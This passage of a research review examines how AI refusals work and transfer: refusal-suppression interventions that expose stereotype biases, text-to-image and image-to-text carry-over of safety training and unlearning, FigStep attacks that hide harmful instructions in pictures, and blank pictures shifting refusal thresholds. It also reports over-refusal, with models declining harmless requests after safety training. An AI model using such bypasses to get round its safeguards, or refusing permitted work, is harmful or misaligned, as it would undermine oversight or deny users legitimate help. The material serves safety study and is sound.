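Himelstein and colleagues argue that their intervention revealed these biases without adding any. They first used Llama 3.1 8B to check the requests from which they had derived the refusal pattern, and it found no content about social groups in any of them. This makes it unlikely that the pattern contains a particular stereotype, but it doesn't show that reducing the pattern affects only refusals. The same activations might also help a model detect that an answer would be insulting, which could affect which answer it chooses as well as whether it refuses.

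The second check paired questions that Llama 2 7B had refused with the answers it preferred after the intervention, and separately with answers it did not prefer. The unaltered model's activations for the two sets formed separate clusters. But the sets contain different words, and if one has "Muslim" where the other has "Buddhist", any language model will represent them differently. The clusters were furthest apart in the first layer, where a network has done little more than encode the words. The check shows that the activations contain information distinguishing the two sets, but it can't establish that the unaltered model prefers one of them.

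The third check used *BBQ*, the benchmark in which "unknown" is the right answer to ambiguous questions. The intervention barely changed Llama 3.1 8B's bias scores. The score for race, for example, went from −1.15 to −0.48, on a scale where physical appearance scored about 15. But the share of ambiguous questions that the model declined also barely changed, from 73% to 69%, so the stable bias scores are unsurprising. When the researchers removed the "unknown" option, the intervention cut refusals from 69% to 37% and the answers became more biased. In this case, it matters whether the bias was there before.

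They also repeated the intervention with ten versions of the refusal pattern, and the resulting sets of answers overlapped by at least 75%. Two runs of an attack that adds text to the prompt had produced noticeably different biases, so the internal method is more consistent. But each version came from 128 harmful requests drawn from the same 256, so any two versions would share about half their requests. If reducing the pattern distorts answers, all ten versions could distort them in the same way.

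Independent results give some reason to suspect side effects. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) applied similar interventions in *SteeringSafety* and measured what else changed. One test asked models to agree or disagree with toxic statements about social groups. After the researchers suppressed refusals, Llama 3.1 8B did much worse on this test, while Qwen2.5 7B was almost unaffected. The intervention also often changed the models' answers to short ethical dilemmas, which call for moral judgment rather than refusal, and in some cases made those answers up to 26% worse. Siu and colleagues don't claim to know why this happens. Llama may have already agreed with the toxic statements without saying so, or the intervention may have impaired its ability to recognize what is wrong with them.

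Together, the checks make it unlikely that the intervention created the stereotypes, but they don't show how much it strengthened them. Sun and colleagues' findings on race also raise the possibility that a biased answer comes from something other than a concealed judgment about people.

A more direct check would use questions that a model sometimes answers without intervention. In the first section's notation, an intervention that only removes refusals should lower r and leave p unchanged, so the model should favour the same groups to the same degree before and after. Llama 3.1 8B would suit this test because it already answered most of the questions. Llama 2 7B refused most of them, but Meta also published the version without post-training. Researchers could give that version the same questions and check whether the preferences recovered from the refusing model are as strong.

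## How far safety training carries beyond the channel it was given in

If refusal training changes a judgment itself, the change should also show up in channels the training did not cover. Researchers can check this by training a model in one channel and testing it in another. Most have used requests for dangerous instructions or facts about invented people. It is clearer what the model should say in those cases than when someone asks who looks dangerous.

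The results are easiest to interpret when the training doesn't carry over to a second channel, because it then hasn't weakened the model's judgment there. If the model starts refusing in that channel too, its judgment may have changed, or the refusal may have spread without a change in judgment.

### Typed requests read aloud

In 2024, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o's refusals of harmful typed requests carried over to speech. OpenAI converted its written safety tests to audio with a text-to-speech system and graded transcripts of the spoken replies. The model avoided unsafe replies 95% of the time in text and 93% in audio. It did not refuse harmless requests 81% of the time in text and 82% in audio, so the audio safety score didn't come from refusing more requests overall.

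This is an easy case because the spoken and typed versions contain the same sentences. A request for bomb-making instructions is harmful because of its words, and a model that recognises those words in speech can treat the request much as it would if it were typed.

A question about the voice itself has no typed equivalent from which a refusal could carry over. For example, a transcript of someone reading out a shopping list gives a model almost nothing from which to judge the speaker's intelligence. OpenAI trained GPT-4o separately to decline such judgments, and the 93% result is weak evidence about those judgments.

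### Text refusals that failed on pictures

Training a language model to handle pictures can weaken its refusals even when there is no picture. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) compared the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5 7B with Vicuna, the language model it was built on. LLaVA answered 6.5% of a set of harmful typed instructions, compared with 3.3% for Vicuna. For another model, MiniGPT-v2, the rate rose from 0% to 19%. LLaVA's training data included some harmful material, but removing what a classifier could find only partly restored the refusals.

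The researchers then tried to repair LLaVA with two kinds of safety data. One was an existing set of harmful typed requests with safe replies, and the other was VLGuard, their own collection of 2,000 pictures and about 3,000 instructions with suitable replies. They added the same 5,000 ordinary examples to each. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that LLaVA answered, counting any reply without a standard refusal phrase as an answer.

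| Test | Before | After text-only safety data | After VLGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful typed instruction, no picture | 6.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Harmful instruction about a harmless picture | 87.5 | 85.1 | 0.9 |
| Harmful picture | 72.6 | 56.6 | 0.2 |
| Harmful instruction written inside a picture | 90.4 | 87.0 | 0.0 |

Refusals learned from text barely carried over to pictures. VLGuard has an advantage on the second and third tests because they come from the same collection as its training examples. But the last test, FigStep, comes from a different group, and the contrast there is just as large.

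The ordinary examples may be part of the cause. They came from LLaVA's original training data, which mostly pairs pictures with questions the model should answer. So in the text-only repair, every refusal came without a picture, and nearly every example with a picture had a helpful answer. A model could learn from this mixture that a picture means it should answer. Training can make the channel itself the cue for refusing, even if the developer didn't intend it.

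Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, looked for a cause inside the network. They gave models either 20,531 pictures of things such as guns, knives and blood, or their captions, and asked for a description of the harmful content. Qwen-VL-Chat declined for 86.9% of the gun captions but only 5.7% of the gun pictures.

With captions, refusals began in particular layers, where the network attended closely to words such as "gun". Blocking attention to those words in these layers reduced refusals more than blocking it elsewhere. In the same layers, a picture's activations were not very similar to its caption's. Adding the caption's average activations to the picture's made the models refuse many more pictures.

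Their explanation is that a picture of a gun doesn't put the network into the state that triggers the refusal. The last experiment fits this but isn't conclusive. The added activations also carry the caption's content, so the model may have refused partly in response to that.

Xu and colleagues also trained a model to represent pictures more like their captions, without including examples of refusing harmful pictures. It refused to respond to 30.8% of the pictures of guns, compared with 2.0% for LLaVA-1.6, which uses the same language model. That language model refused to respond to 52.5% of the captions, so more than half of its tendency to refuse carried over to pictures.

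Newer models still show this gap. In 2026, *CSR-Bench* tested 16 models with a picture and a question, and again with one typed sentence that combined the two. The test includes 378 requests to judge people by their appearance, such as whether someone looks competent or suitable for a job. Models often did worse with the picture across the subsets on safety, needless refusal and bias. The comparison is flawed because the typed sentence may state what the picture only shows, making a request to stereotype easier to recognise.

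### Unlearning in text, tested on pictures

Machine unlearning is training that tries to remove something a model has learned without starting again from scratch. Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, reasoned that pictures and words both end up in the language model, so unlearning harmful content there with text alone might protect both channels. Their training minimised

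total = −0.5 × (loss on a harmful answer) + (loss on a refusal) + (change in replies to ordinary requests)

The loss on an answer is low when the model assigns that answer a high probability. The minus sign therefore makes harmful answers less likely, the second term makes refusals more likely, and the third discourages other changes. Only the second term is refusal training in the usual sense.

In LLaVA-1.5, text-only unlearning cut the rate of harmful replies from 75.7% to 7.5% on one set of attacks that combined pictures and text, and from 37.5% to 1.8% on another. Unlearning with both pictures and text reduced the rates only to 28.5% and 21.0%, and took more than six times as long. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute these weaker results to a narrower range of training examples, so the comparison doesn't show that text is the better channel to train in.

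Zong and colleagues had found almost no carry-over from text to pictures in the same model. In *One Modality to Forget Them All*, Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) later applied the same kind of unlearning to LLaVA-1.5 and two other open models, InstructBLIP and IDEFICS. Text-only unlearning cut the success rate of FigStep attacks on LLaVA from 86% to 1%, whereas the rate was still 87% after Zong and colleagues' text-only safety training.

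Safety training on text can therefore carry over to pictures, depending on how developers do it. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that ordinary safety training teaches a fixed reply to familiar requests, whereas unlearning also turns the model away from harmful answers it has begun to write. The ordinary examples included in the training may matter too. In both unlearning studies these were typed questions, so nothing in the text-only training taught the model to be more helpful when it received a picture.

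FigStep is also a fairly easy test of carry-over because its pictures show harmful instructions as written text. As with OpenAI's spoken requests, the model gets familiar wording in a different format. Even this success was fragile. Balaji and colleagues made 90 more pictures of harmful text in eleven styles, including role play, disguised wording and other languages. A safety classifier flagged 16% of LLaVA's replies as harmful, 19% of InstructBLIP's and 39% of IDEFICS's. Between 58% and 69% of replies contained no refusal phrase, though some may have been garbled.

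Balaji and colleagues conclude that unlearning changed what the models tend to write without erasing what they know. That is plausible, since a model can't give instructions it no longer knows. But their table gives no rates from before the unlearning for these 90 pictures, so it can't show how much the unlearning had reduced the harmful behaviour.

### Image training tested on text

Refusals about photographs would have to carry over in the opposite direction, from pictures to text. Balaji and colleagues tested this by training models to unlearn harmful requests that came with pictures, then giving them 72 typed prompts on the same subjects, such as explosives and drug synthesis. The table shows the percentage of replies to the typed prompts that the classifier flagged as harmful, and the percentage with no refusal phrase.

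| Model | Harmful, before | Harmful, after | No refusal, before | No refusal, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 15.3 | 2.8 | 95.2 | 3.1 |
| IDEFICS | 31.9 | 9.7 | 100.0 | 31.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 36.1 | 13.9 | 73.6 | 40.3 |

The training clearly carried over, but less completely than from text to pictures, where the classifier flagged fewer than 0.5% of replies as harmful. The classifier's rates are probably too low for both directions of transfer. Three people checked a sample of replies and found that it had missed 74% of the harmful ones from models that had undergone unlearning.

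Balaji and colleagues attribute the differences to how each model connects pictures to language. InstructBLIP compresses every picture into 32 vectors, which may force the language model to handle pictures and words in similar ways. LLaVA passes on many more vectors and may have developed partly separate ways of handling the two. This explanation is only a reasonable guess, because the comparison includes just one model of each design.

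The researchers also varied which part of the network they trained. Training only the image encoder, or only the part that connects it to the language model, had no effect on typed prompts. This is unsurprising, because a typed prompt never passes through the encoder. A developer who puts a refusal in the encoder therefore can't expect it to change what the model concludes from text.

The researchers then compared the network's activations before and after unlearning, using a similarity score on which 1 means no change. After text-only unlearning, LLaVA resisted nearly all the harmful pictures in FigStep, but its internal representation of harmful pictures scored 0.95. The researchers infer that text and images share a late step that determines whether the model answers, and that the training changed this step. The result suggests that a refusal can spread to a second channel while the network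 still represents the content there much as before. It doesn't prove that the rest of the processing was untouched, because an overall similarity score can miss a small change that matters.

Refusals can also spread too far. When Zong and colleagues trained LLaVA on VLGuard without the 5,000 ordinary examples, it answered only 41.6% of a set of harmless typed questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process, down from 91.2% before the training. A readiness to refuse had carried over from pictures to text, and the model had become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

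Both groups' image training paired pictures with typed instructions, so none of these results shows what carries over from pictures alone. A question about a stranger's photograph also pairs a picture with text, and a model might learn to refuse the words "who is more dangerous?" wherever they appear. It would then also refuse when the people are described in text, without having changed its view of either person. More generally, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) found in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* that refusal directions taken from text also work on images and video, though imperfectly.

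### Facts about invented people

Unlearning a fact about a person is closer to the case of the two photographs, because the network has to connect a face with something the picture doesn't show, such as where the person lives. There is also a right answer, so researchers can measure whether the network still makes the connection after unlearning.

For *Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench*, Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024) invented 500 people, each with a generated face and details such as a birthplace, job and home. They trained two models on these profiles, then tried to make the models forget 5%, 10% or 15% of the people. Half of the benchmark's 20,754 questions come with a picture, and half are text only.

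In one comparison, LLaVA-1.5 was made to unlearn facts about 25 people, using either text alone or text with pictures. Text-only unlearning did more to stop the model from writing out the facts, even when the question included the person's face. Unlearning with pictures worked better on multiple-choice questions that included the face. Text-only unlearning therefore seems to carry over substantially to questions with pictures, at least when the model has to write the answer itself.

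However, the model seems to have got worse at everyone. The following figures are for the same unlearning method on the same model.

| | Multiple choice, before | Multiple choice, after | Fill in the blank, before | Fill in the blank, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People to forget | 51.7% | 44.4% | 25.8% | 17.2% |
| People to keep | 46.1% | 39.1% | 27.8% | 19.0% |

Accuracy fell by almost the same amount for the people the model was supposed to remember as for those it was supposed to forget. General damage to the model would affect both channels and could easily be mistaken for carry-over. The model could also fill in only about a quarter of the blanks before unlearning, and *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) warns that unlearning scores are difficult to interpret when a model never reliably learned the facts.

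In *CLEAR*, Dontsov, Korzh and colleagues (2024) tested unlearning on 200 invented authors, using 4,000 typed questions and 3,770 captioned pictures. They found that unlearning in both channels worked better than unlearning in either one alone. They also criticise Chakraborty and colleagues for using safety datasets, which can show that a model has stopped giving harmful answers but not that it has lost specific knowledge.

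CLEAR uses a model that never learned about the authors to be forgotten as a reference point. On its measure of remaining knowledge, that model scored 0.19 and the fully trained model scored 0.35. Training the model to reply "I don't know" to questions about those authors, the method most like refusal training, lowered the score only to 0.33. A method that treats the old answers as dispreferred lowered it to 0.22, with little harm to the model's knowledge of other authors. Four of the eleven methods reached zero, but they also scored zero for the other authors.

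These scores need some caution, because *Cross-Modal Unlearning via Influential Neuron Path Editing in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) found that small changes to the training settings often made models collapse on CLEAR, though results on MLLMU-Bench were steadier. Still, the "I don't know" result is what one would expect if training mainly changed the reply.

### Which direction carries further

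*Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026) tested several unlearning methods on real-world facts in Qwen3-VL-8B and also found that forgetting was incomplete. With every method, accuracy on the target facts fell by a smaller proportion in the other channel than in the one used for training. Unlearning with pictures and text carried over to typed questions better than text-only unlearning carried over to questions with pictures.

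Balaji and colleagues found the opposite for harmful requests. The difference may come from what the pictures contain. In FigStep, the picture contains the harmful words, so training on text covers most of what the model needs to recognise. A picture of a person contains no name, and the model may get from the face to the facts by a path that text-only training did not change. The study of facts also used a newer model, which may explain part of the difference.

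*CAUSE* (2026) checked facts one at a time and found that many could still be recovered through at least one channel after conventional unlearning. Training on both channels removed more of them, but often damaged what the model was meant to keep.

The closest parallel to a blocked route comes from *Reasoning-Aware Cross-Modal Association Unlearning in Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (2026). The researchers edited a model to stop it revealing facts about a person when shown that person's picture. They then repeated the questions with the wrong picture or a blank one. The table shows how much the model leaked, as a percentage.

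| Picture | Before the edit | After the edit | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own | 50.3 | 7.4 | 85% |
| A different one | 22.5 | 19.0 | 16% |
| Blank | 15.5 | 13.2 | 15% |

The researchers present this as a success because they wanted a precise edit that leaves other inputs alone. But it would disappoint someone who wanted the model to lose the facts, since the model still leaked most of what it had leaked before without the right picture. Some of that leakage may be lucky guesses, which no unlearning could remove.

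In the second-to-last column, the model leaked less with the person's own picture than with no picture at all (7.4 against 13.2). If the edit had only cut the link between the face and the facts, that picture should now be about as useful to the model as a blank one. The simplest explanation is that the model still recognises the picture and now withholds the facts when it appears, much as it would if it were refusing.

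A stricter standard would cover every way of reaching the information. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) defines forgetting someone as losing the ability to retrieve, associate or reconstruct facts about them from text, pictures or relationships, and it includes tests that combine several clues. Clues can together reveal a fact that none of them reveals alone, just as combined proxies in lending can reveal a protected trait.

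### Training on reasons

Safety training may also fail to carry over between situations within one channel. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's Kutasov and colleagues (2026) studied how far training carries between different situations in text, using older Claude models. After they trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though giving advice is a different task from acting well. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, also helped, as did training on stories about AIs that behave well.

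When they instead trained on cases like those in the test, the model improved on the test but not in separate audits. Someone who looked only at the test would have thought this training worked. A developer could make the same mistake with photographs, because a model that learns to refuse questions about one set of strangers will probably refuse them for a new set too, and that could look like a broader change.

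The known examples of refusal training for photographs look more like training on cases than on explanations. In OpenAI's example for GPT-4V, the target reply was an apology that gave no reason. A developer could instead train on explanations, for example that a tattoo or a shaved head is poor evidence of how someone will behave. That reason also applies to a typed description and to a decision about who gets a flat. Kutasov and colleagues' results make it plausible that such training would carry further, but their experiments did not test judgments of strangers or a change of channel.

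In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, which found that some kinds of training carry over and others don't. Developers should therefore test whether training carries over rather than assume that it does.

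None of these experiments trained a model to stop judging people in one channel and then tested whether it still judged them in another. Dangerous instructions are also an imperfect substitute for such judgments, because their harm comes from the model stating the answer. A refusal that spread to every channel would prevent that harm but could still leave the letting agent's ranking of applicants unchanged.

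## Whether text and images trigger refusal by the same mechanism

Safety training in text sometimes made models refuse harmful pictures and sometimes had little effect on whether they did. Three studies from 2026 examined the internal workings of vision-language models to see how text and images each trigger refusals. All three used harmful requests, such as requests for dangerous instructions, and none tested judgments about who looks dangerous. They are still relevant to refusals about people because they help separate what a model recognises from how readily it refuses.

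### Refusals that followed the question more than the picture

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, tested ten open models on 472 harmful requests, combining three kinds of question with eight image conditions. The question was the harmful request itself, an unrelated harmless question, or a neutral question asking for the steps of the activity in the picture. The image conditions were no picture, a blank one, random noise, an ordinary photograph, a harmful scene, and the harmful request written out in three styles. The table shows the percentage of requests that five of the models refused.

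| Model | Harmful question, no picture | Harmful question, harmful scene | Harmless question, ordinary photo | Harmless question, harmful scene | Neutral question, harmful scene | Neutral question, harmful words in picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7 | 76.9 | 18.4 | 18.6 | 62.1 | 78.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0 | 98.1 | 17.7 | 25.4 | 89.2 | 95.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 | 91.5 | 7.3 | 5.5 | 57.8 | 89.2 |
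| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 99.5 | 19.2 | 17.4 | 89.1 | 99.5 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 79.2 | 67.8 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 10.4 | 61.7 |

Five of the ten models refused harmful questions more than 90% of the time whatever the picture, and nine of the ten refused harmless questions less than 26% of the time, even when the picture showed a harmful scene. Li and colleagues conclude that a model's decision to refuse depends "primarily on the text query".

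The low refusal rates for harmless questions are weak evidence for this. A model may recognise the violence in a picture and still answer an unrelated harmless question, because the picture gives it no reason to refuse. Several models refused about as often with ordinary photographs as with harmful scenes, perhaps because the question had nothing to do with either.

The neutral question is a better test, because any harm has to come from the picture. Four models refused about 90% of harmful scenes in this condition, so a picture can trigger a refusal without harmful wording in the question. GLM-4.1V refused only 10%. All ten models refused more often when the picture contained the harmful request as text.

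### The units behind a text refusal

Li and colleagues then searched each network for the units (small components that each output a single number) that produce refusals. They looked for units that behaved differently when the model refused, then neutralised candidates to see whether refusals became less likely.

With typed requests, they found between 48 and 130 such units per model (88 on average), less than 0.01% of the total. Neutralising them lowered refusals of harmful questions by 43 percentage points on average and hardly changed scores on a general knowledge test. With harmful pictures and the neutral question, the same search found at most nine units in any model and none in two. Neutralising those units reduced refusals for pictures like the ones used in the search but had no consistent effect on others.

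The text units also affected refusals of pictures. Neutralising them reduced refusals of harmful scenes under the neutral question by 9 to 33 points in nine of the ten models. In Gemma-4-31B, these refusals fell by 26 points, almost as much as the 27 points for harmful questions. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they fell by 25 points, against 72 for harmful questions. More than half of the picture refusals remained in every model, so pictures seem to trigger refusal partly through these units and partly in some other way.

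Li and colleagues also report that refusal of text depends on about five directions in the network's activations, while refusal of pictures depends on at least fifty. They removed the directions that best separated harmful from harmless inputs and counted how many refusals disappeared.

This comparison is less convincing. In Qwen2.5-VL, removing five text directions cut refusals by only 5 points, and removing a hundred cut them by 7. The effect leveled off early, but nearly all the refusals remained, so the method may have missed most of what produces them. For pictures, removing five directions cut refusals by 33 points and removing fifty cut them by 53, but removing the same numbers of random directions also cut them by 11 and 25 points. Subtracting those cuts leaves 22 points for five directions and 28 for fifty, so five directions produce most of the effect. Some other models showed a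 steeper rise for pictures, but those tests had no comparison with random directions. In GLM-4.1V, removing five text directions cut refusals by 48 points, but the model refused pictures too rarely for a comparison.

### Telling requests apart and deciding when to refuse

A model may refuse more harmful requests because it recognises them better, or because it now refuses more of everything. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no decisions, distinguishes these explanations. It assumes that each request gives the model some evidence of harm, and that the model refuses when the evidence passes a threshold. Harmful requests give more evidence on average, but some harmless ones give more than some harmful ones.

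Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F the share of harmless ones. Then

separation: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

threshold: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. A higher d′ means that refusals distinguish harmful from harmless requests better. A lower c means that the model refuses more readily.

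Suppose a model refuses 84% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones. Its developer then makes one of two changes.

| | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| After lowering the threshold | 93% | 31% | 2 | −0.5 |
| After improving separation | 93% | 7% | 3 | 0 |

A test with only harmful requests would give both changes the same score, although the first makes the model refuse almost twice as many harmless requests.

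Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, used this method on 13 models, keeping the typed requests the same and changing the system prompt. The average threshold was 0.55 under prompts that emphasised answering and 0.30 under prompts that emphasised refusing, and every model's threshold moved in that direction. The effects on separation were smaller and less consistent. An instruction to be careful therefore mostly made models refuse more, without making their refusals much more accurate.

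### What an empty picture changed

*A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* applied the same analysis to a plain white picture. The researchers tested 17 open models, five of them with written reasoning both on and off, for a total of 22 settings. Each setting received 1,319 harmless requests that sound risky and 655 harmful ones, with and without the picture. No request mentioned a picture.

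The blank picture clearly moved the threshold in 17 of the 22 settings, making ten stricter and seven looser. Qwen3-VL-2B's refusals of harmless requests rose from 40% to 74%. In one version of LLaVA-1.5, refusals fell from 62% to 29% for harmful requests and from 21% to 5% for harmless ones, while its separation stayed at about 1.1. Everyday photographs usually had about the same effect as the blank picture, but neutral text of the same length usually did not.

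The researchers do not explain why some models became stricter and others looser, but two pairs of models in their results suggest that post-training plays a part. The LLaVA version trained without refusal examples from VLGuard, a safety dataset with pictures by Zong and colleagues, became looser, while a version trained with them became stricter. The standard Qwen3-VL-8B became stricter, while the edition trained to reason at length became looser. Training may have taught some of these models to treat a picture as a reason for caution, even when it shows nothing.

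The position of the picture helps show where it affects refusals. These language models process their input from left to right, so a picture placed after the request can't change how they encode the words of the request. Refusals still shifted clearly in 14 of the 19 settings where the picture came after the request.

In Qwen3-VL-8B, the researchers also measured how the picture changed the activations just before the reply. Adding the average change to requests without a picture raised refusals from 44 to 65 out of 100. Removing it from requests with a picture lowered refusals from 81 to 64. Random changes of the same size had no clear effect. The picture therefore seems to act at least partly on the final decision to refuse. It could still be changing the network's judgment of harm at that late stage, and the researchers make no claim about whether it does.

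### How far the two studies conflict

The blank-picture researchers quote Li and colleagues' conclusion about text and images and call it incorrect. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of requests. Li and colleagues kept only harmful requests that at least eight of their ten models refused as plain text, and they used ordinary harmless questions that almost no model refused. A half-point shift towards refusing would raise a refusal rate of 50% to 69%, but a rate of 97% only to 99%. The blank-picture study used many borderline requests, where the same shift is much easier to see.

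The effect appears in Li and colleagues' own tests, where adding a blank picture raised Qwen3-VL-2B's refusals from 85.6% to 95.6% for harmful questions and from 6.1% to 15.3% for harmless ones. By the formulas above, the threshold moved by 0.58 towards refusing, while separation hardly changed (2.6 before, 2.7 after). The same calculation gives shifts of 0.47 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.36 for Qwen3-VL-8B, but close to zero for some of the other models.

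The two sets of results are compatible. Replacing a harmful question with a harmless one changed refusal by 78 to 97 points in Li and colleagues' models, whereas the blank picture never changed it by more than about 34 points in the later study. The wording matters more when a request is clearly harmful or harmless, and a picture can decide borderline cases. "Primarily" is defensible on that reading, but it doesn't mean that safety tests can leave out pictures.

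### A refusal direction from text, applied to pictures and video

Both studies drew on earlier work with text models. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, traced refusal to one direction in a model's activations. Researchers usually estimate this refusal direction by subtracting the average activations for requests the model answers from the average for requests it refuses.

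D'Incà and colleagues estimated the direction from text requests alone, then strengthened it while models responded to pictures and video. In a test that paired harmful videos with innocuous wording, Qwen3-VL's refusal rate rose from 28.8% to 88.2%, while InternVL3.5's rose only from 4.7% to 11.9%. These figures cover only harmful videos, so they don't show whether the models also began to refuse harmless ones.

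The researchers tested both harmful and harmless pictures, and their first attempt failed on the harmless ones. Picture activations were shifted towards refusal whatever the pictures showed, so strengthening the refusal direction made models refuse almost indiscriminately. Suppose a harmless photograph scores 5 along that direction and a harmful one scores 6. If any score above zero counts as a reason to refuse, the method pushes both towards refusal.

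The researchers averaged the activations for randomly coloured images to estimate the part common to all pictures, then subtracted it. If that average is 5.3, the harmless photograph now scores −0.3 and the harmful one 0.7. The method strengthens refusal only when the corrected score is positive, so it leaves the harmless photograph alone. With this correction, the model Molmo2 refused 7.3% of harmless pictures, down from 99.2%, and 68.1% of harmful ones, down from 97.1%.

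Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, found a similar overlap between refusal and the presence of a picture. They compared the text refusal direction with the average change that a picture makes to the activations, at three depths in each of five models. On a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the similarity averaged 0.35 and was positive in all fifteen comparisons. Harmful and harmless pictures changed the activations in much the same direction, so most of the change seems to come from the presence of a picture rather than its content.

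The overlap may help explain how an empty picture can affect refusals, but it doesn't predict whether the picture will increase or reduce them. The similarity was positive even in LLaVA-1.5, where adding pictures sharply reduced refusals.

### Whether models just understand pictures less well

These results suggest that text and images partly share a recognition of harm, but that the step from recognition to refusal depends on which of the two the model is given. Research on text models makes this separation plausible. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, by Zhao, Huang and colleagues, found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. Strengthening the harmfulness direction could make a model treat harmless instructions as harmful, while strengthening the refusal direction tended to make it refuse without reversing its judgment of harm. *HARC* (2026) proposes training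 models to tie the two directions together, which would be pointless if they always changed together.

But models might be worse at recognising harm in pictures. Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) argue something similar in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*. They used probes on the network's activations to separate safe from unsafe typed requests, but the probes were less accurate when the input included a picture. They conclude that pictures lead models to overestimate how safe a request is.

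D'Incà and colleagues' correction offers another explanation for the failed probes. If every picture shifts the activations in roughly the same way, a boundary learned from text ends up in the wrong place for pictures, even if harmful and harmless pictures still differ from each other. Subtracting the shared shift made the two kinds of picture easier to separate.

Molmo2 provides the most striking evidence that a model can recognize harmful pictures without refusing them. Before the intervention, it refused 0.2% of harmful pictures and 0.1% of harmless ones, so its refusals hardly distinguished the two (d′ of about 0.2). Afterwards, d′ was about 1.9. The method used no examples of harmful pictures, so the difference must have come from information the network already had. Some of that information may be superficial, such as the presence of blood or weapons, but it was enough to guide refusals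 once the researchers strengthened the model's tendency to refuse.

Evidence from models' replies is harder to interpret. In a pilot test, Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, found that Qwen3-VL-8B responded safely 98.3% of the time when the text expressed the harm and 53.3% when only the picture did. In 37% of the 200 unsafe replies they read, the model seemed to overlook the risky part of the input. In the other 63%, it responded to that part without raising any concern. In one case it correctly identified a firearm and then gave general advice on swapping its parts.

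So not recognising the object probably explains only a minority of these failures. However, a model can recognise a firearm without recognising that the request is risky, and the replies can't show whether it missed the risk or noticed it and answered anyway.

Words can also override what a model gets from sound or pictures. *Words Speak Louder?* (2026) tested a model on video clips whose words pointed to one answer and whose sound or picture pointed to another. The model was right on 17% to 59% of these clips, depending on the test. Without the words, it was right on 63% to 87%. It could evidently use the sound and picture, but it relied on the words when they were available. The clips did not test safety, so the result is only an analogy for refusals.

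The blank picture is the clearest problem for the simpler explanation, because it contains nothing to misunderstand yet changes how often models refuse. Poor understanding probably still contributes to the difference between text and images. All ten of the models Li and colleagues tested refused harmful sentences inside pictures more often than harmful scenes, possibly because a sentence states the request exactly, whereas the model has to infer it from a scene.

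Researchers could estimate the two contributions by presenting the same harmful and harmless requests as both text and pictures. Poorer understanding should lower d′ for pictures, and c should shift if the step to refusal depends on the channel. The researchers would also need to examine activations, because Molmo2's refusals had a d′ near zero even though its activations differed between harmful and harmless pictures.

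### What this implies for questions about people

Recognising harm in a harmful request means recognising what the user is asking for, whereas with "who is more dangerous?" it would mean recognising that the question calls for a judgment the picture can't support. That is separate from whether the network leans towards person B, and none of these studies measured anything like that. In the first section's notation, they concern r, the refusal rate, not p.

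If refusals can change while the network encodes the words of a request exactly as before, refusal training could in principle make a model stricter about photographs without changing its associations with tattoos or age. This would fit Gupta and Chakraborty's finding that visual information can persist when a model declines to answer.

When a model refuses to compare A and B from photographs but compares them from a typed description, the blank-picture result suggests that the mere presence of a picture might account for part of the difference. Questions about people may be especially sensitive to this, since OpenAI's image model sometimes refused and sometimes granted the same request in *Physiognomy Revisited*, as one would expect of requests close to the threshold for refusal.

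A simple control would be to attach a blank picture to the typed description. If the model then refused as often as it does with the photographs, the faces would not be needed to explain the difference. In a model that pictures make more permissive, adding one would reduce refusals instead. The letting agent's assistant might refuse to say which applicant sounds dangerous when the agent types only the question, but answer when the agent also attaches the flat's floor plan.
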